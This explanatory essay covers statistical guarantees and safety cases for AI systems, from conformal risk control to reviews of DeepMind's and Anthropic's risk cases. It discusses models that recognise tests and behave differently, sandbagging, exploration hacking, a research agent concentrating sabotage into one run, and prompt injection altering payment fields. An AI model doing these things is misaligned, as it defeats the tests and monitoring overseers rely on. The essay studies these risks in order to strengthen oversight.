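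A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and rated the HC-RLHF model less harmful on 46, more harmful on 29 and equally harmful on 25.

The cost model is a bigger weakness in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues used safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point of Safe RLHF's cost scores. HC-RLHF learns from comparisons alone, which can't fix a zero point. The test can establish with 90% confidence that the average score is below zero, but zero no longer marks the border between safe and harmful.

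Student's t-distribution is also a poor choice for rare harms. If the cost is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, a sample with no harm has a standard deviation of zero, so U is zero whether the sample has 40 answers or 4,000. The paper mentions Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which only requires bounded costs. For 4,000 answers, it adds a margin of about 0.019 at 95% confidence. This is valid but much looser than the 3/n rule, which gives 0.00075 for the same harm-free sample.

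The guarantee applies to a single test, but a developer whose model fails will probably adjust something and try again. If each attempt gives an unsafe model a 10% chance of passing, seven attempts with fresh test data give a 52% chance that at least one passes. Dividing δ among the planned attempts keeps the total chance of passing an unsafe model at or below δ, but makes each test stricter. If the developer gives up and deploys the base model instead, the guarantee does not cover it.

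### Setting a filter instead of rejecting a model

HC-RLHF accepts or rejects a whole model. Conformal risk control keeps the model and sets how strictly to filter its outputs. G-CARB, the gate for office agents, used this method to limit the share of runs that contain harm.

The method allows a setting only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the risk budget α, where k is the number of the n logged examples in which that setting would have let harm through. Adding 1 to k covers the worst case, in which the next example is harmful. If the next example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples, its chance of being harmful is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1).

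The words "equally likely to be any" are the exchangeability assumption, which requires that shuffling the logged examples together with the new one not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. It fails when the logs were collected before an attacker learned how the filter works, or when they come from an earlier version of the model.

The guarantee is also easy to misread. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each tap or swipe, and the agent carries out only those that score below a calibrated threshold. Setting α = 0.01 limits the share of all *proposed* actions that are both harmful and carried out to 1% on average. Feng and colleagues write instead that it ensures at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. If the filter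 passes only a fifth of the proposals, up to 5% of the actions carried out could be harmful.

### Judging a new policy by an old one's records

A developer who wants to replace a safe policy with a better one has records only of the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the developer can compute how likely each policy is to choose an action, even though nobody knows how the world will respond to it.

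Suppose the old policy gives a certain kind of risky answer 1% of the time and the new one gives it 40% of the time, a ratio of 40. Among 1,000 logged answers from the old policy, about ten are risky. If two of those did harm, each counts as 40 when estimating the new policy's harm rate, which comes to 2 × 40/1,000 = 8%. With a ratio of 5 instead of 40, the estimate would be 1%.

The method limits this ratio for every possible answer and uses conformal calibration to choose the limit. At deployment, the system samples answers from a policy and randomly rejects some, so the remaining answers follow the restricted policy. The developer can change the risk budget without retraining.

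Ordinary conformal risk control needs a monotone loss, meaning that a stricter setting never increases it. Many useful measures aren't monotone, such as the share of an answer's claims that are false. If one claim in ten is false, filtering out a true claim raises that share from 10% to 11%. Prinster and colleagues therefore start at the safest setting and loosen it only as long as every setting up to that point stays within the budget. Their proof replaces monotonicity with a stability condition, roughly that changing one calibration record barely changes the result.

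The experiments applied the approach to medical question answering, choosing which data to collect next, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate risk limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that nobody could make.

This works only if the world stays the same and the old policy was safe. A harm that never appears in 1,000 logged answers may still have had a probability of 0.3% under the old policy. If the ratio can be as high as 5, the new policy could produce that harm 1.5% of the time. Limiting the ratio is much better than leaving it unlimited, but the records still can't certify behaviour far outside what the old policy did.

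### A certificate for a model that keeps changing

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital whose AI medical assistant learns from local cases every week. A contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check, such as a check of dosages. Each update changes the model, so old answers aren't exchangeable with new ones. The hospital also monitors the failure rate continuously, and a bound that is valid at one planned time can fail if people check it every day and act on the first good result.

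Their solution uses an imaginary gambler for each confidence threshold. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that fewer than 5% of the answers that clear the threshold will fail the check. With a bet size of 0.5, a passing answer multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025, and a failing one by 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone looks.

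Once the gambler's stake reaches 20, the hospital can start releasing answers above that threshold. This takes 122 passing answers if none fail, and each failure adds about 26 to the number needed. Because the method tests 15 thresholds at once, it requires a higher stake, which takes about 250 passing answers to reach. It then uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified, or withholds every answer if none has.

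The theorem limits the failure rate among released answers to α plus a slack that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. With δ = 0.05, the main term of that slack is 22 percentage points after 100 released answers and 2.3 points after 10,000, each multiplied by the same unspecified constant. The bound is therefore loosest at the start, even though Khosravi and Huo motivate their method with the danger of an early cluster of failures.

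The experiments went better than that. The failure rate among released answers stayed within its limit in all 480 simulated streams from eight benchmarks, and in the main comparison the method released 53% of answers on average. Ordinary conformal risk control also stayed within the limit, but it released no answers in 26 of 48 settings. The new method also stayed within the limit in 100 runs with models that kept learning during the run. However, the limits were generous. On medical exam questions, the limit was 20%, and 11.4% of the released answers were wrong.

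Khosravi and Huo also reordered the questions in 16 adversarial ways. Their method still had no violations, but it released no answers in nine of them. The abstract's claim that the method keeps releasing answers in every case is therefore wrong, although releasing none is right when nothing can be certified.

Khosravi and Huo point out that the certificate covers only what the automatic check can detect. The certificate is also useful only when the result of the check arrives late or takes too many resources to get for every answer in advance. A hospital that can run the check before releasing an answer should simply block the answers that fail.

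### Averages that hide the dangerous field

When an agent pays an invoice, its tool call has fields such as the amount, the account and a message. Text from a supplier's email may reasonably influence the message, but hidden instructions in that email should never change the account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how a certificate for the average field can miss such a change.

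An average violation rate of α across all fields allows a rate of up to α/p for a type of field that makes up a share p of them. In the paper's data, about 12% of fields were targets, such as recipients and accounts, so a 1% limit on the average rate allows violations in up to about 8% of targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through untrusted text, a filter with a 10% limit on the average rate had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

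Rahman and colleagues give each type of field its own threshold and budget. Across six language models on recorded runs, this cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.7% to 0%, but it also interfered with about 31% of harmless fields. When the system rejected every flagged call, the agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 35.1% without a defence. Restoring the flagged field to a trusted value, where there was one, raised the completion rate to 25.2%.

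The 3/n rule limits how finely one can divide the budget. A 1% certificate at 95% confidence takes about 300 examples, but the data for all six models contained only about 91 fields with passwords or other credentials, enough for a certificate of about 3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands, which brings back the averaging on a smaller scale. Their certificate also covers only field values. An agent can fill in every field correctly and still pick the wrong tool or leave out a necessary step.

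### One failure in a million

For a widely used language model, even a very low failure rate means many failures. The table assumes a billion queries a day.

| Failure rate to certify | Clean trials needed | Failures a day that the rate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Generating three million responses is affordable, but having people judge them at one a minute would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. An automatic judge is faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the bound on the true failure rate doubles. The trials must also be independent, which rules out using three million rewordings of a thousand prompts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer trials, but each method adds an assumption.

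Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from test queries to larger numbers of queries. They measure the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, which can be well above zero even if a single response looks fine. They then fit a line through the ten riskiest queries. A straight line on their scale means that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. If the riskiest of 100 queries fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for 100,000.

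Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude, from as few as 100 queries to as many as 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to test further, but a factor of ten is a large error for a certificate. The method assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data, and that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is not true when attackers adapt to the model.

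Importance sampling makes a rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) add a vector to a model's internal activations that makes it more likely to give harmful answers. They sample from this altered model and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. On their benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

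Estimating how often a model does harm by sampling from an altered version requires access to the model's weights and assumes that both versions do harm in the same ways. The sample will usually miss harmful answers that the altered model rarely gives, which makes the estimate too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found related problems when estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in small models. Some estimators often returned exactly zero, while another tended to overestimate.

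Angell and colleagues also show why a certificate for one prompt is of little use. When another language model reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%, although neither wording was an attempt to trick the model.

The judge's errors matter more as harmful responses get rarer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely response, but the judge flagged at least one of 10,000 sampled responses for 74% of the requests. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests even if every response were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and these mistakes may account for some of the increase.

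OpenAI has tried to make test queries more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. They use the share of bad responses to forecast how often the new model will respond badly after release. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations and that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about ten. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the forecasts were right 92% of the time about whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

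This is probably the best available evidence about everyday failures, because the prompts come from real users. It assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which is less likely if the new model can do things the old one couldn't. The number of conversations also limits how low a failure rate it can establish. If all 1.3 million conversations were used to test one model and none went wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3 per million, or 2,300 failures a day at a billion queries a day.

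Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the simulation's limited resolution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method can estimate smaller probabilities without access to a model's weights. But it generates artificial prompts, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

### When the model recognises the test

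All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But Williams and colleagues write that most safety evaluations are recognisable as tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it classifies an input as a test. If it classifies 96% of trials as tests, only the other 4% provide any evidence. Three million clean trials then contain 120,000 informative ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate for inputs the model does not classify as tests rises from one in a million to 25 in a million. If the model classifies every trial as a test, no number of trials gives a bound. Exchangeability fails even if the test prompts are exactly the ones that users will send.

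The worst case may not hold, because a model can consider that it is being tested and still answer as it otherwise would. A developer can look for a difference in behaviour by comparing the trials in which the model raised the possibility of a test with those in which it didn't. But the two groups may contain different kinds of prompts, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down. If the behaviour is rare, the comparison also needs very many trials in the smaller group.

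The trials may still be representative if the model suspects a test as often in real conversations as it does in the trials. But that suspicion would have to continue after release, when users will give the model evidence that no test contained, such as news from after its release date.

More realistic tests should help. The Decoder reports that models don't notice OpenAI's simulation, which is plausible for a test built from real conversations. Realism is harder to achieve when testing agents, because the developer has to simulate the results of their tool calls. Everyday conversations also offer few opportunities for serious harm. A developer who wants to know what a model would do with access to a bank's payment system has to invent the situation, which makes the test easier to recognise.

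A developer could also alter the model's activations to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, much as Angell and colleagues alter activations to produce harm. That might reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but it would be evidence about an altered model. Importance sampling can't usefully correct for the alteration, because its weights would recover the original model's failure rate in the test, where the original still suspects that it is being tested.

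The remaining option is to collect the evidence in real use, as Khosravi and Huo do. Their certificate rests on the hospital model's answers to actual questions, so it doesn't matter whether the model could recognise a test. But somebody has to be able to check those answers, and that may become harder. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. A certificate from real use also bounds the failure rate without accounting for how severe the failures are. A hospital assistant that gives 10,000 correct answers and then a fatal one has a failure rate of 0.01%, far below the 5% in its contract.

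## Can any of these assurances stand in for a safety case?

Convergence theorems, filters and statistical certificates can all be evidence in a safety case, but none can replace one, because each supports only part of the argument. A hospital that has certified its assistant's failure rate, for example, still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable and whether anyone would catch the failures in time. A safety case brings the answers to such questions together in one argument about a particular use.

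### From reactors to language models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case to 1965, when Britain formally introduced it for the nuclear industry. Carmakers, healthcare providers and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. A company making a safety case has to argue that its own system meets a goal set by a regulator, instead of following a fixed list of rules.

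Many safety cases for AI consist of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose the claim is that the hospital robot hits someone on at most one trip in a thousand, and the evidence is 3,000 trial trips without a collision. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case because the trials took place on the same ward and at the same times of day as the robot's deployment, and a bumper sensor would have recorded any contact. A challenge to the case, or defeater, might be that the sensor doesn't register a light knock against a walking stick. The engineers then have to fix the problem or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

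Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have borrowed the safety case format, but Feakins and colleagues argue that they have left out much of the method behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, work on the case begins during design. Engineers identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to reduce it, and keep the case up to date until the system retires. An aircraft's safety depends on careful decisions throughout its development as well as on successful test flights. Frontier-AI developers mostly start the case when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong.

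The omission matters because researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their record in other industries. If developers leave out the methods behind that record, the record is no longer a good reason to trust their safety case. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a case only confirms what its writers already believed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found its safety case full of errors, partly because the people involved assumed an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe anyway.

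AI developers can't fully copy the aviation method. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers build traditional systems to a specification, while developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. But developers do choose the training data, the reward and the cost, and a safety case should justify those choices. A convergence theorem belongs in that part of the case, as evidence about how the developer built the model.

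### A small case for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a hospital wants to let nurses on one ward ask a language model about medicines. The supplier has fine-tuned the model with a primal-dual method and a learned cost, then frozen its weights. The safety case's top claim is that on this ward, for the next six months, at most one answer in 100,000 will lead to serious harm. To derive this from how the supplier trained the model, the hospital needs at least five supporting claims.

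| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | A challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The cost captures the harm | Pharmacists' checks of the cost model's scores on the trained model's answers | The cost model misses wrong doses in fluent answers |
| Training reached the promised policy | A convergence theorem and the training records | The theorem assumes a table, but the policy is a neural network |
| The hospital runs that policy | A record of the weights, instructions and settings | The supplier compressed the weights to save memory |
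| Use resembles testing | A sample of nurses' questions | Patients' relatives start using the assistant |
| The remaining failures are tolerable | Records of the errors that pharmacists caught | Staff stop checking answers that are nearly always right |

A convergence theorem supports only the second claim, because it can hold when all the others are false. It applies to any cost function that meets its conditions, including one that gives every answer a cost of zero. Every policy is then within the limit, so training can converge to a very harmful one. The proof covers only training, so it is still valid if the supplier changes the weights afterwards. Its guarantee is an average over the training prompts, which may differ from the questions people ask later. It also shows that the expected cost stays near a threshold that people chose, but not that this much harm is acceptable.

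Even for the second claim, the supplier has to show that the theorem's conditions held in this training run. Since no theorem covers the usual way of training a large network, most of the evidence for it would have to come from the training records.

The third claim matters because developers can be wrong about what they are running. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it hadn't noticed earlier. The disclosure made one of its past risks from chemical and biological weapons look worse.

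The hospital would not need the second claim if it tested the installed model directly, because the top claim requires only a safe policy, not the best one training could have found. About 300,000 independent test answers without serious harm would support the claimed rate with 95% confidence. The hospital would still need separate evidence for the claims about harm, real use and tolerable failures.

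### How confident can the hospital be?

Suppose experts are 90% confident in each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 95% confident in all five, the hospital would need about 99% confidence in each.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for part of a published case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each. They got this figure both by multiplying the confidences and by adding the doubts (seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%). They suspect that such high confidence would be very hard to achieve for judgements about the future, and a complete case would have many more components.

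The 59% is confidence in the argument. It doesn't mean the model has a 41% chance of being dangerous, because a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and also knows that such predictions are right 19 times out of 20.

Doubt about the argument can still matter more than the failure rate in the claim. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident in its case, and that if the case is wrong, one answer in 100 does serious harm. The expected rate is then at most

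0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00051

or about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. If a better theorem reduced the claimed rate tenfold, the total would hardly change.

The 59% also depends on the claims being independent. With 90% confidence in each, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Subtracting the five 10% doubts from 100% gives the 50%, which is a lower bound however the claims depend on each other.

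For a given level of doubt about each claim, a shared cause of failure raises the probability that all five hold. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the supplier's records describe a different version of the model, which would undermine every claim. If other, independent problems raise the total doubt about each claim to 10%, the probability that all five hold is about 72%. Dependence can also lower this probability. For example, a narrow set of training prompts may help training converge, but it also makes real use less likely to resemble testing.

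A shared cause has the opposite effect when a case has several arguments for the *same* claim and needs only one of them to be right. Two independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, are both wrong 1% of the time. With the 5% shared flaw, they are both wrong about 5.3% of the time. Barrett and colleagues suggest using diverse arguments to avoid multiplying confidences, but this helps much less if the arguments rely on the same records or tests.

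### A case that relies on convergence

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely much more on convergence. They describe theirs as the first safety case sketch whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by inventing results.

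Debate is a way to train a model on questions that people can't easily judge. One copy of the model defends an answer, another looks for weaknesses, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, the first player breaks its argument into smaller claims and the second estimates how likely each is to be true. If honest answers win, then training a model to play well should also make it honest. The safety case needs four claims:

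1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither player could do much better with any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit ε.
4. An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The evidence for the first claim is thin. To show that training has settled, Buhl and colleagues propose checking that rewards have stopped rising much and that outputs look roughly reasonable. But training may have settled somewhere other than the global equilibrium. The theoretical evidence that training can find that equilibrium comes from tabular games, for which efficient algorithms exist. They call this weak evidence because their game isn't tabular, and say they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck elsewhere.

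Rewards can also level off because the models avoid winning strategies, which is called exploration hacking. The safety case therefore needs "exploration guarantees", evidence that the models haven't passed up large rewards. One suggestion is to hold one player fixed and keep training the other against it. If the fixed player's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't avoiding winning strategies. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain robust guarantees, and call this a major gap.

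Reaching equilibrium in training would not establish the third claim, because questions in deployment may differ from those in training, and a model might behave honestly only while it expects training to correct it. In the sketch, training therefore continues throughout deployment. The developer uses debates to evaluate every answer and action, and retrains the model after every k decisions.

Because the model may already have made k decisions before a correction, this works only if a single mistake can't do much damage. Buhl and colleagues bound the total loss over T decisions by a quantity of order

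ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause. If k is 100, T is a million and ε′ is 0.001, the first term is 100,000ρ and the second is 1,000ρ, leaving out constants. A company might accept this if the worst mistake wastes a minute of computing time. It would be useless for the hospital's assistant, where one decision could kill a patient.

To limit the damage, the research agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back a research paper and the developer resets the datacentre. Further debates check the paper before anyone uses it. Buhl and colleagues argue that effective sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent could take in one run at its permitted error rate.

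A low average error rate isn't enough to rule out sabotage. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.001, which allows ten errors per run on average. If sabotage takes 100 errors, the agent could make 100 in every tenth run and none in the others. Resetting the datacentre stops errors from building up across runs, but doesn't stop the agent from concentrating them in one. Buhl and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed error rate with a probability distribution, which would have to account for this possibility.

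The second claim also has gaps. It requires that human judges have no large systematic biases, and that small changes in the players' probability estimates don't change the outcome of a debate. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of the second condition blank. They conclude that the whole argument is "not strong with current techniques", though they think it could become much stronger. Even then, a proof of convergence would establish only one of the argument's four claims.

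### What outside reviewers found

Companies have so far relied more on the argument that their models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argued that doing so would require both situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities.

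*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of about four person-months spent looking for weaknesses in that safety case. The reviewers found that the case didn't define severe harm or specify whether the system included tools and long-term memory. It covered "internal deployment" but left unclear whether that meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It also acknowledged several challenges without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

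The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million. Neither involved concealment. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both were also accidents, so they show that access to important systems can be enough to cause great damage, but not that a model could carry out a deliberate plan without stealth.

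The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. It could have been underperforming on purpose. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case for one or intended it as research. They attributed the safety case's shortcomings to the state of the field and praised the company for publishing enough to make a review possible.

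A safety case based on a model's lack of ability also holds only for a limited time. Google DeepMind is trying to make its models more capable, and the reviewers note that some of the abilities that would undermine the case also make a model more useful.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader case about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Most of its eight main claims are about likelihood, and none is that training converged. For example, it calls severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice "very unlikely". Four arguments support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and alignment tests. A model that recognised tests could weaken more than one of these arguments at once, which the report lists as a limitation.

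In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

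This was a fairly light review of a single document, and Anthropic had the right to block its publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR reviewed a different part of the report, on the risks of automating AI research, with much more access to internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

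METR could agree with Anthropic that the risk is low and still find the case for that conclusion inadequate. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, that reason becomes weaker with each more capable model. The case would then have to rely much more on the safeguards and alignment evidence, the parts METR found least convincing.

### Proofs, probabilities or no case at all

Some researchers want proofs to do much more than they do in these cases. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

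Such a proof would be much more useful to the hospital than a convergence theorem because it covers what the system does rather than how training proceeds. It can cover situations that no tester thought of, and other people can check it without trusting the developer. Shields already work this way for robots with simple, known dynamics.

But the hospital would still have to show that the specification defines harm correctly and that the model matches the ward. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model or measure the physical world well enough to extend strong guarantees to the most worrying threats. For the assistant, a complete model would have to predict how a nurse interprets an answer and how a patient responds to a drug. AI systems that are good at mathematics can make proofs easier to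 find, but someone still has to check the model against reality.

This objection is much weaker when the claim is narrow. A proof that software never lets an order exceed a dose limit needs no model of the patient, and it can support one claim in a larger safety case. Lee and colleagues take this approach, listing formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, which also include experiments, expert judgement and data from use.

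A probabilistic case combines such evidence without requiring a complete model of the world, and the developer can update it as monitoring produces new data. Its weakness is that many of the probabilities are judgements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. Anthropic's eight claims are a step towards a structured case, but it would be hard to say what observation would refute a claim that something is "unlikely".

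A more pessimistic view is that companies probably won't produce high-assurance safety cases for very capable models, especially if progress is fast. Suppose tests leave a 3% chance that a model is secretly misaligned and would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and the company wants the risk to be at most 0.25%. Its other safeguards would then have to stop such a model at least 11 times out of 12, and the company would need convincing evidence that they could. It would also have to protect the model from theft by governments, and it might lose its market position if it paused to do this while competitors continued.

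In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the latest version of the company's scaling policy drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a developer can fail to make a convincing safety case and release the model anyway.

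Some sceptics would rather have developers report evidence of danger than argue for safety. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that writing safety cases harms researchers' thinking and that they should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development. This is good practice, but the Nimrod case shows that even an industry with established methods can fail to follow it.

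The pessimists may well be right about the most capable models, since even METR's agreement that risk was low rested mainly on what current models couldn't do. Their argument is weaker for the hospital's assistant. The hospital can restrict it to a short list of medicines, have pharmacists check every dose, and compare its errors with those nurses made before it was introduced. If the safety case is still too weak, the hospital can decline to use the assistant, and would lose far less by doing so than a leading AI company would by pausing.
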